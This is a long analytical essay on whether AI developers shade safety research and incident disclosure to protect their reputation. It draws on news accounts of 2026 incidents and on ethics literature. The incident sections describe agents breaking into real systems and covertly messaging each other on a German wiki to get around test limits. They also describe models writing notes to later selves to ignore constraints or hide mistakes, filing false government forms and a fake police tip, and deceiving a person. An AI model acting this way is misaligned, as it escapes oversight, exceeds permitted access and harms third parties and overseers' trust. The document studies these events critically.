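If a developer divided its safety budget in proportion to these costs, counting harm to the field would raise the share for embarrassing outputs from about 0.25% to 6%. Catastrophe would still get nearly all the money. But if the developer estimated the chance of catastrophe at one in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000, the bottom row would fall to $10 million and $20 million. Counting harm to the field would then rank the embarrassing output above catastrophe. The distortion is therefore likely to be largest at companies that think catastrophe is very unlikely.

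The best insider evidence comes from Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 about his time at OpenAI. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from the same year, quotes him at length. He found that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, but that they focused more on practical risks than on theoretical ones. He counted hate speech, political bias, self-harm and help with making biological weapons as practical risks, and AI systems that seek power as a theoretical one.

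French-Owen's account gives one employee's impression of where the effort went, but it doesn't fit the complaint very well. OpenAI's framework tracks biological weapons because they could kill huge numbers of people, and a user's self-harm is direct harm whether or not the press reports it. He also doesn't say that OpenAI chose these risks to protect its reputation, so that part of the complaint is an inference.

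What customers want may explain some of the pattern. One commenter on the forum post argues that a business cares whether its AI supplier will cause it trouble, but has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that lowers the risk to humanity, because the business bears only a tiny share of that risk. The post's author replies that safety for customers and safety for humanity overlap. If a model diverted computing power to unauthorised tasks, that would annoy a customer and might also be an early sign of something much more dangerous.

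The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper is right, the reorganisation would not show that OpenAI had shifted the team's effort to preventing embarrassing outputs.

Embarrassing outputs can also be useful. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The forum post argues that such failures may be good for safety because they are obviously bad but not catastrophic, which adds to pressure for stronger rules and better procedures. If that is right, a developer that counted only the damage to the field would overstate the episode's overall harm.

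### Research that stays inside the company

Employees of several leading developers have said that their companies keep some safety research to themselves. Their reasons are less clear, and even *On closed-door AI safety research*, which raises concerns about the practice, says that ordinary reasons probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes time. Some safety methods would also help competitors build more capable models, and some findings would help criminals get around safeguards. Text about misbehaving AI could also end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave.

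The clearest report of reputation affecting publication concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than competitors' models. The newspaper documented the new review process, but the motive is the former researchers' allegation. Even if they are right, the company was protecting Google's standing against its rivals rather than the field's reputation.

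Accounts from OpenAI differ. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on such risks. He added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure and that an average colleague might have a different experience, so both accounts may be accurate.

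A former OpenAI policy researcher told the post's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. TEPCO's managers were similarly reluctant to announce a risk before they had dealt with it. At an AI company, this reluctance would hold back the papers that outside researchers most need, since they can't work on problems they haven't heard of.

Adler's experience comes closest here to showing concern for the whole field, since a paper about human extinction reflects badly on every developer. But resistance to such a paper could also come from concern for the company alone, or from doubts about the research. His experience therefore supports only a fairly weak inference that developers have held back findings to protect the field.

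Researchers at Anthropic gave the author a more favourable account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort. Both were describing their own employer, and neither account covers what happened to any particular finding.

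Some secrecy about safety methods suggests that developers care too little about harm to the field. A company that wants customers to see it as the only safe supplier has a reason to keep its best safety methods from competitors. If it were seriously worried about harm to the field, it would share those methods, because a competitor's accident would hurt it too. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues found this competitive attitude among autonomous vehicle companies. Their interviewees described safety knowledge as a private advantage, and one called data "the new gold".

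In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft took a step towards sharing when they signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The forum's published material on the agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer. A commenter on the post asked how many staff the forum had, what its budget was and what its workshops had achieved, and the author conceded that they had not independently checked whether it was effective. INPO, the nuclear industry's equivalent, could by contrast cite its inspections and grades.

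### Leaders who frighten the public

ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported in September that industry leaders were issuing dire warnings and calling for steps to slow AI down. If AI companies wanted above all to keep people calm, their leaders would not talk this way, so the warnings are good evidence that developers do not systematically play down catastrophic risk to protect their field.

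Not every leader approves of how AI developers talk about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August that it was surprising how much of their discussion was "filled with doom". Wilkins (2026) quotes him in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, which accuses executives of treating public anger as a messaging problem.

American politicians have also complained about the warnings. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Axios, 24 October) that lawmakers and White House advisers see AI leaders as a serious political liability. They say that AI leaders add to an already strong backlash when they talk of catastrophe, sometimes while promising prosperity in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "panic-inducing commentary". The article offers no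 evidence that the warnings turned people against AI, and people may be more worried about their jobs.

Executives who heeded the complaint would weigh the public's alarm before mentioning a danger, as TEPCO's managers did. But some sources in the same article want more information from the companies. Administration officials also accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" about specific incidents, although the company says it briefed them after completing its reviews.

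A company can easily give too many general warnings about AI and too few specific ones. A general warning applies to every developer, mostly refers to the future, and may even make the speaker's products sound impressive, whereas an admission concerns something one company's product has already done. Amodei's speeches are therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic would publish a finding that made Claude look worse than its competitors.

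Defining severe harm precisely can also provoke backlash. Curi reports that Anthropic faced criticism for proposing a law that defined an AI catastrophe as an incident with 50 or more deaths, though California's law and OpenAI's governance framework already use similar figures. Opponents can easily present any such threshold as the number of deaths a company finds acceptable. Developers that expect such attacks have a reason to keep their definitions vague, which would make their priorities harder to check.

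### Researchers outside the companies

Independent researchers don't sell AI models, but they also have to consider how people will react to their work. If they stage an alarming demonstration, critics may say they designed the test to get a frightening result. Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a careful version of this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on whether AI systems secretly scheme against their users to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and saw human traits that weren't there, and that AI researchers risk doing the same.

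This criticism can improve research without silencing anyone, because researchers can answer it with better controls and clearer theories. But a demand that researchers avoid alarming the public would apply to sound results as much as to weak ones, and probably more, since sound results are harder to dismiss.

Researchers can also be criticized for staying silent. The virologists who privately discussed a laboratory origin for COVID-19 in 2020 were still facing questions about it years later. But researchers are easier to blame for publishing a false alarm than for withholding a true finding, which usually goes unnoticed. Someone who mainly wants to avoid criticism will therefore withhold findings too often. Researchers who depend on AI companies for model access may have another reason for caution, though this is an inference from their position, not a documented pattern.

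Even the worry about training data doesn't clearly justify silence. Alex Turner, the AI researcher who coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for this worry, does not think people who are pessimistic about AI should stop sharing their opinions. He doubts their silence would make much difference among the trillions of other words and word fragments used in training. He suggests that developers instead filter researchers' published warnings out of the next model's training data.

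## Has concern for reputation shaped which AI incidents are disclosed?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had acted without permission on other people's computer systems, mostly during training or tests. The companies disclosed some of these incidents within days, while outsiders exposed others. Worry about bad publicity probably delayed at least one disclosure, but the evidence is about OpenAI's concern for its own reputation. No source shows that either company kept quiet to protect the reputation of AI developers in general.

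A long gap between an AI incident and its disclosure doesn't prove that the developer kept it secret, because the developer may not have noticed what its model did until much later.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected or governments heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | July | 19 July | Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
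| OpenAI: German wiki | May to July | Some weeks before 4 September | EU: by 7 September; wiki's host: not by 9 September | 4 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: government forms | May and August | Late September | State Department: 8 October | 9 October |

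### The victim published first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems with "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out.

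Two days is fast, but OpenAI could hardly have expected the secret to last. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack and had strong reason to look for the attacker. When discovery is that likely, even a company that cares only about its reputation is better off confessing.

OpenAI was slower to release details. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) also quotes a spokesperson who promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, but gave no date.

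### The German wiki

Two months before that announcement, other OpenAI agents began leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers. OpenAI had allowed them to read web pages but not to write on them, and they used the site to share ways around the limits of their tests. Willison dates their first posts to 24 May. A moderator started deleting the posts on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

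It is much less clear when OpenAI found out. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story of 4 September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cites two people who said officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, which might mean someone there had noticed the posts by then. But the agents could also have stopped because their test had ended.

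The public learned about the wiki because two people went looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face breach. Sydney Von Arx runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd is a trader who became an AI researcher. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) notes that they found the messages in late August by searching the open web, without a tip. They also saw signs that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen, because Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it their report in advance. After the story was published, OpenAI confirmed the incident in a post on X.

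Other investigators then searched the web for text identical to the messages on the wiki. By 9 September they had found more than ten further sites, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. The first discovery led to the others within five days, just as reporters in the earlier example found one of three hidden incidents and then the other two.

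Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five of the other sites, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. OpenAI may have written to the wiki's operator, who had spent hours cleaning up and whom Reuters couldn't reach. The people who ran the site were surely entitled to know about the incident, though people can disagree about whether the public was entitled to hear of thousands of odd messages on an obscure website. If OpenAI knew for weeks and wrote to nobody, it concealed the incident from the people who ran the site.

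OpenAI reported the wiki to at least one regulator, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). A report sent in August would suggest that OpenAI informed officials while avoiding publicity, whereas one sent on 5 September would suggest that news coverage prompted the report.

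Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki when it refused, it withheld information it had been asked for. The published dates are too vague to show whether it knew.

### Incidents that OpenAI found late

Embarrassment over the wiki led OpenAI to change how it discloses incidents. On 17 September, it published six cases of *misalignment* (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended) under a new voluntary procedure. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

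Some of those six cases happened entirely inside OpenAI's training runs, where models wrote notes telling their later selves to ignore constraints or hide mistakes. No outsider could have found these cases, and they were bound to attract bad press. OpenAI published them anyway, which shows that it does not always hide what it can.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most had happened in May or June, and most of the delay in publishing them came from late detection. All four of the newest cases dated from June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment on 26 June, but OpenAI did not find out until September, so it could not have disclosed the payment for about the first two months.

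Late detection excuses some companies more than others. OpenAI said it had since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards models for successful results, so its monitoring in June covered less than that. By Dye's argument, a developer with a reputation to protect has a reason to monitor little. There is no evidence that OpenAI limited its monitoring for this reason. Monitoring also takes money and computing power, and the company had underestimated what its models could do.

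In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". We can't tell from those dates whether OpenAI took three months to notice the breach or noticed it early and waited, but either way the government had no warning during that time.

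Outsiders also continued to announce incidents. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky, an AI consultant, stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (2026) that the news came from the affected organisation, not from OpenAI.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

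OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two at first, and published its account on 30 July.

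Neither of those two organisations had noticed anything. Because no victim was looking for a culprit, Anthropic could probably have kept the break-ins secret, so its report is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes disclose what it could hide. A company that followed the earlier model would disclose such an incident only if it expected disclosure to do it fairly little harm. OpenAI's admission nine days earlier may have reduced that harm, because the second company to admit a problem usually gets less attention than the first. It also let Anthropic compare itself favourably with OpenAI, which Anthropic did by listing several differences between their incidents, the first being that it had found its own through a "proactive review".

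The episode also shows that one company's disclosure can help others. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement, a competitor found three break-ins that it hadn't known about, and apparently no one else had either.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. A contractor's test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but it was misconfigured. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, so they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

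On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. The most worrying model mostly carried on when they made it clearer that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blamed two kinds of misalignment: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on the model's own statements.

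The same report disclosed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff came across the relevant records in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited both the first search and the first explanation. Haste explains the missed incident well. It explains the mistaken account less fully, because the mistake was also convenient. A wrongly configured test is easier to fix than a reckless model, and a contractor shares the blame for it. Wishful thinking may have played a part, as it seems to have done when Cruise's executives concentrated on the other driver. But a company set on deceiving people would not have published the experiments that contradicted it.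 (METR was about to examine the records, so a false explanation might not have survived for long anyway.)

Anthropic had less control over the disclosure of another incident. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged. CNN's Liu and Gold reported that the model had tried to deceive a real person, but that the institute saw no evidence of real-world harm.

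### Visa forms and the White House

After Anthropic discovered in late September that its models had submitted forms on government websites, it took at least a week to contact those affected, compared with three days in July. It told the State Department on 8 October that a model had filed 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. The next day it briefed the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, and late that Friday evening it published a report (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

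Companies often release bad news late on a Friday because fewer people will read it. Anthropic may have done this with its report, or it may have published as soon as it had spoken to the White House. The report did not name the government bodies involved, but Philadelphia's police said they were one of them. A model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Anthropic said it had told every agency concerned and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

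The task force was not satisfied. It announced that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Two weeks later, Curi reported the accusation that Anthropic was "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it briefed officials after completing its reviews. The accusation and the reply could both be true. If a company always finishes its review before notifying officials, they know nothing until the review ends, and the people whose systems the company entered may not know either.

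Anthropic has a reasonable argument for waiting, since it had to correct its quick explanation in September. But officials can check their own systems without an explanation, so the company could have told the State Department in September that a model had submitted visa forms and explained the cause later.

The politician Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the July incidents, received an answer on 24 August, and called it insufficient in a letter of 2 September. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. The company had said in July that it was withholding most records to protect the organisations its models had attacked. That is a good reason to withhold logs, but a count of incidents would not have identified anyone.

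### Pressure to keep quiet?

The most direct testimony about motive comes from anonymous people who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters about the wiki. Two said that OpenAI had kept the incident quiet during the Hugging Face fallout. Four said that some of the company's investigators had wanted to look more widely into such activity, but that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted. A spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false".

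Willison calls this denial "quite narrow". It covers lawyers and one incident, but does not address whether managers resisted, whether anyone opposed a wider search, or why the company told nobody about the wiki. When Reuters asked about the silence again a few days later, OpenAI gave no reason.

The allegation became more serious as other journalists repeated it. Nolan writes that employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, but the Reuters story describes resistance to an investigation and doesn't mention any order to stay silent. Reuters did not name its sources for the original allegation, and people who lose an argument at work may describe the other side unfairly. But several people gave compatible accounts, and OpenAI did not dispute in its public statement that it had known.

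Willison finds a cover-up hard to believe, since the evidence was on public websites for anyone to read. His objection has some force. Von Arx's group eventually counted 23 further sites. If each of 24 sites had a 5% chance that somebody would recognise the messages, the chance that at least one person would do so was

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

At those odds, staying silent was a bad risk. But OpenAI may have known about only one of the sites, and then the chance would have seemed to be 5%. Executives in the middle of a crisis may also not have calculated the odds at all. Cruise's staff, for example, kept giving reporters a misleading account even though more than 100 employees knew the truth.

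### Explanations that don't involve reputation

Late detection explains most of the delay in OpenAI's list of 19, but not the weeks when the company reportedly knew about the wiki. An unfinished investigation could explain those weeks only if OpenAI had to fully understand an incident before mentioning it. Anthropic published its July report after six days and said it would update the details if they changed.

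Victims sometimes ask a company to keep a break-in quiet, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on OpenAI to show "radical transparency" and release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Leitner could not have asked for silence about the wiki incident, because nobody from OpenAI had spoken to him.

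The agents had written on old websites by exploiting a weakness in the sites' software. Security is a sound reason to withhold the technical details, since a full description might have helped spammers do the same. But it does not justify failing to warn the people who run the sites, because they can fix the weakness.

A company about to list its shares has a further motive to avoid bad news, and lawyers may limit what it says in the months before the sale. Both could make it more cautious about everything it publishes. Seetharaman and Satter don't mention a listing as a reason for the silence about the wiki, so this explanation is speculation. Such caution would be another form of concern for the company's own reputation, in this case among investors.

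OpenAI blamed the lack of an agreed standard. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures, but had treated the wiki as another example of misalignment, for which they have none. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) largely accepts this explanation, noting that OpenAI had signed a European code with deadlines for reporting serious harm and security breaches, but that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

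The distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI applied it to its own case. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. If a developer decides for itself whether an event is a security breach or a research finding, and only breaches require prompt disclosure, it will be tempted to call doubtful cases research findings. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI was free to say nothing, but not why it did so. The company had published other examples of misalignment without a standard, so it could have published this one.

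No single explanation fits the whole record. In the wiki case, the anonymous sources' account fits best, perhaps along with uncertainty about what kind of event it was. A company already facing questions about one group of runaway agents had an obvious reason not to announce another.

### The company or the field?

Reuters' sources gave the fallout from OpenAI's own breach as the reason. Anthropic likewise defended itself in its July report, partly by contrasting its incidents with a competitor's, which would be an odd way to protect AI developers as a group.

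Anthropic's September report is even harder to reconcile with a wish to protect the field's reputation. The company cited its own models' misconduct as a reason to slow development of the most advanced AI. The argument may also benefit Anthropic by making it look responsible, but it does nothing to reassure the public that AI is under control.

Developers would have had reason to fear that disclosing these incidents would harm the field. According to Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, members of the European Parliament responded to the wiki story by calling for the EU's AI Office to use its new powers against the risks of AI agents instead of relying on companies' own reports. The White House responded to Anthropic's visa forms with demands on every AI company. Both incidents therefore affected competitors, although the people who had to clean up DseWiki would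 probably not consider a duty to report harmful.

Public silence about an incident doesn't show whether a developer is protecting the field's reputation or only its own. Private communication with competitors would be more revealing. A developer worried about the whole field would want to warn the others, because their agents might be doing the same thing and the next scandal would hurt everyone, while one worried only about itself would tell no one. Anthropic publicly urged other developers to search their records. In its stories, Reuters doesn't say whether OpenAI warned anyone about the wiki before September.

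Direct evidence may take longer to appear. TEPCO's admission that it had feared anti-nuclear movements came out long after the events, as did the virologists' unredacted emails. Fifteen American states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR. Either investigation could turn up messages in which someone gives a reason for delaying disclosure.

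## Is loss of public trust a harm that developers may rightly count?

Suppose investigators found a message showing that a manager at an AI company delayed a disclosure to protect the whole field. Many people would call that a cover-up. The manager might answer that a backlash hurts people too, and that a responsible company thinks about everyone its decisions affect. Both claims are true, which makes it harder to say what is wrong with the delay.

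### The case for counting it

If the consequences of an AI failure matter, they should matter whether they follow directly or through a political reaction. A patient who suffers because legislators suspended a useful AI agent is as badly off as one who suffers because a faulty agent switched off a dose check. Likewise, the deaths that economists link to reactor closures after Fukushima are just as real even though the closures were a political response to the accident.

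Fairness is another argument for counting this harm, because a careless developer damages a shared reputation that others worked to build. Larkfield's rival may have spent years testing its agent, and Larkfield can destroy much of the value of that work in one night. People outside an industry also notice this danger. *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* quotes a participant who feared that after a single objection "the whole sort of research thing could be in jeopardy". When interviewers described a plan to give researchers access to police records, 17 of 24 participants cited risks of this kind as their reason for wanting to be asked for consent again.

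Medical ethicists already treat public trust as a reason for caution. In *Limits to research risks*, Miller and Joffe ask how much danger a study may pose to volunteers who consent but won't benefit. They find no fixed limit, but they cite the angry reaction to deaths such as Jesse Gelsinger's as one reason for caution, because research depends on public support. They admit the public may be wrong about how much risk is acceptable.

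Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, think loss of public trust is a poor basis for limiting research risks. They imagine a study that gives each of ten volunteers a 50% risk of death, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If the study were wrong because it lost public trust, researchers could solve the problem by running the study in private, or while a war distracted the public. But the study would still be wrong, because it would probably kill about five people.

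Given that argument, trust can't be the only reason for a safeguard, but it can still be an additional one, and Larkfield already has a reason to protect patients.

### Judging in their own cause

Developers gain from public approval, so they are poor judges of how much its loss would hurt everyone else. Medicine has the same problem. *Foundations And Task Forces* describes a 2001 task force of American medical colleges that warned that competing interests can affect how researchers enrol patients, analyse data and report harmful side effects.

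A developer's conflict of interest makes its estimate of the harm less credible, but the harm may still be real. The usual remedy is to have someone else make the estimate. Where nobody else can, it helps to ask what happens if the developer exaggerates. Exaggeration does much more damage in decisions about disclosure than in decisions about precautions. If Larkfield overestimates the harm when choosing precautions, it spends more money and probably makes patients safer, although it may fix the wrong fault first. If it overestimates the harm when deciding whether to disclose an incident, it protects its income and leaves patients uninformed.

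### The public's decision

Suppose a backlash is justified because every hospital agent shares Larkfield's fault. When a restaurant fails a hygiene inspection and loses customers, few people would call that loss a harm caused by the inspector. Similarly, the industry has lost sales because people decided, on good evidence, that they didn't want the product. A developer that treats their decision as damage to be managed is claiming a say in a decision that isn't its to make. *Compensation for cures*, which defends paying volunteers who agree to be infected for medical research, also argues that some scepticism towards medical authorities is desirable.

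But a developer can respect the public's decision and still try not to provoke it. A driver who takes care partly because she wants to keep her licence isn't disputing the state's right to take it away. The public loses nothing if a developer avoids a justified backlash by fixing the fault, but hiding the fault deprives the public of a decision it is entitled to make. If the developer expects a mistaken backlash, it can publish its evidence and argue.

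Some people go further and say that visible accidents are useful because they persuade governments to write needed rules. The history of medical research gives this view some support. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* traces the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report, three foundations of research ethics, to scandals such as the experiments of Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Those were deliberate abuses, and the rules that followed did not make them worthwhile. But if the people responsible had been better at calming the public, later patients might have had less protection. Similarly, a developer that prevents every small, embarrassing failure could keep people calm until a much larger danger causes a disaster.

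The opposing view is that people overreact and that overreaction leads to deaths, as the reactor closures probably did. Sunstein (2025), in *The Outrage Heuristic*, gives a reason to expect poorly targeted responses. In certain personal injury cases, how severely people want to punish closely follows how outraged they are, and they don't consider which penalty would best prevent the next injury. The ratings of one group of six or 12 people also predict another group's ratings well, so a legislature might be nearly unanimous about a law that does little for safety. The point about legislatures is an inference, since Sunstein studied injury cases and not new technologies.

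The answer depends mainly on how well public reactions fit the danger, and the record is mixed. The Bhopal disaster led to a sensible law on chemical inventories, while the Fukushima disaster led Germany to burn more coal. Whether one sees public reactions as useful warnings or as overreactions, neither view justifies secrecy, because people need to hear about a failure to be warned by it and need to know which products have the fault to avoid overreacting. A near miss can also serve as a warning if the developer discloses it, so patients don't have to be harmed for the public to be warned.

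### Being trusted and deserving it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that aiming to increase trust is a mistake. O'Neill (2013) writes in *What we don't understand about trust* that "nobody sensible simply wants more trust." In her view, sensible people want to trust those who deserve it, so institutions should try to be trustworthy.

Suppose ten companies sell hospital agents, and six of the agents are safe. A hospital that trusts all ten companies would score well in a survey of public trust, but the other four agents could hurt its patients. A hospital that trusts only the six companies with safe agents is better off, even though it trusts fewer companies.

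But a hospital that trusts none of them loses six useful products, and its patients gain nothing from the makers' trustworthiness. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) herself agrees with Confucius, who advised a ruler unable to keep all three of weapons, food and trust to give up trust last. The loss of deserved trust is therefore a real harm, and the objection bears more on what a developer should count than on whether it should count anything.

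If Larkfield discloses a fault, people are right to trust it less. Only the distrust that spreads to sound products should count as a harm, and Larkfield may not know which of its rivals' products are sound. Interviewees in *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* feared that a data breach or an oversold promise could turn people against medical research even if it injured nobody. The study concludes that building trust isn't enough, and that the organisations and people involved must also be trustworthy.

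### Policies that nobody could announce

The manager's delay resembles a doctrine from the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick was a utilitarian, meaning he judged actions by how much happiness they produce overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he compared lying with celibacy. Society can safely announce that people may stay single, because most will want to marry anyway. If it announced that people may lie when they like, their reluctance to lie would fade. A utilitarian might therefore tell a useful lie in private and condemn lying in public. Sidgwick added that utilitarians should keep this doctrine fairly secret too.

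Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because an enlightened few decide what everyone else may believe. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams also objects that the theory separates the reasons that justify an action from the dispositions that make people who they are. A company would face this problem if it wanted its engineers to be honest with hospitals by habit, but also to mislead them whenever a manager's calculation favoured it.

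Immanuel Kant held that a political principle is wrong if it is incompatible with being publicly known. John Rawls likewise held that everybody in a society must be able to know and accept its principles of justice. The manager's policy would be something like "We don't tell you about accidents that might make you want to ban our product." If a company announced that policy, hospitals would stop taking its silence as good news, and the policy would no longer work.

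The result of Kant's test depends on how a policy is worded, which is a well-known weakness. Police who announce the date of a raid will find an empty house, but that doesn't make the raid unjust, and they can announce the broader rule that they keep such dates secret. A developer could try to pass the test the same way with "We withhold information when the public interest requires it." The philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would defeat a policy, that counts against the policy only when people would have morally good grounds for the reaction that defeats it. Criminals have no such grounds for leaving the house, but a hospital has excellent grounds for distrusting a supplier that hides accidents.

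In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if only consequences matter, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong in the open. This is hard to deny for a harmless lie that nobody will ever discover. But Sidgwick had in mind impartial people who could reasonably expect to keep the secret. An AI company is not impartial, because it profits from the silence, and it has little reason to expect the secret to keep, because employees leave and logs survive. According to *Publicity in morality*, a reply to their article, De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

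### How a judge ignores popularity

Popular rulings might help courts keep the public support they need, but a judge who weighed popularity for that reason could damage the courts' reputation. The Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct's *Rule 2.4* forbids judges to be "swayed by public clamor or fear of criticism". According to the rule's official comment, people lose confidence in the courts when they think outside influences affect decisions.

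In 1975 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called rules of this kind *exclusionary reasons*, meaning reasons to leave a real consideration out of a decision. In Raz's example, Colin promises his wife that he will choose their son's school only by what is best for the boy. The fees would normally matter, but the promise removes them from this choice, however high they are. If the boy's interests merely outweighed the fees, a high enough fee would change Colin's mind.

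Critics of exclusionary reasons object that people can't choose their motives, so nobody can obey an instruction to act for one reason and ignore another. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, thinks this defeats Raz's version and proposes instead that exclusionary reasons limit what can *justify* a choice. For example, when police obtain a confession by violating a suspect's rights, American criminal courts don't allow the jury to count it, even if it is true. Similarly, a company's board can't inspect its managers' motives, but it can refuse to accept "this would hurt the field" as a justification for silence.

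Adams argues that a consideration excluded by a rule loses its force only for a particular kind of choice and within limits. A vegetarian can agree that a burger is tasty, regret not eating it, and eat it if the alternative is starvation. Adams is answering the objection that no rule could make a real harm irrelevant. For example, if a driver passes a suffering animal on a highway where stopping is illegal, the suffering surely still matters.

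### For precaution, never for silence

A developer could likewise count harm to the field as a reason for more precaution, but leave it out when deciding whether to disclose an incident.

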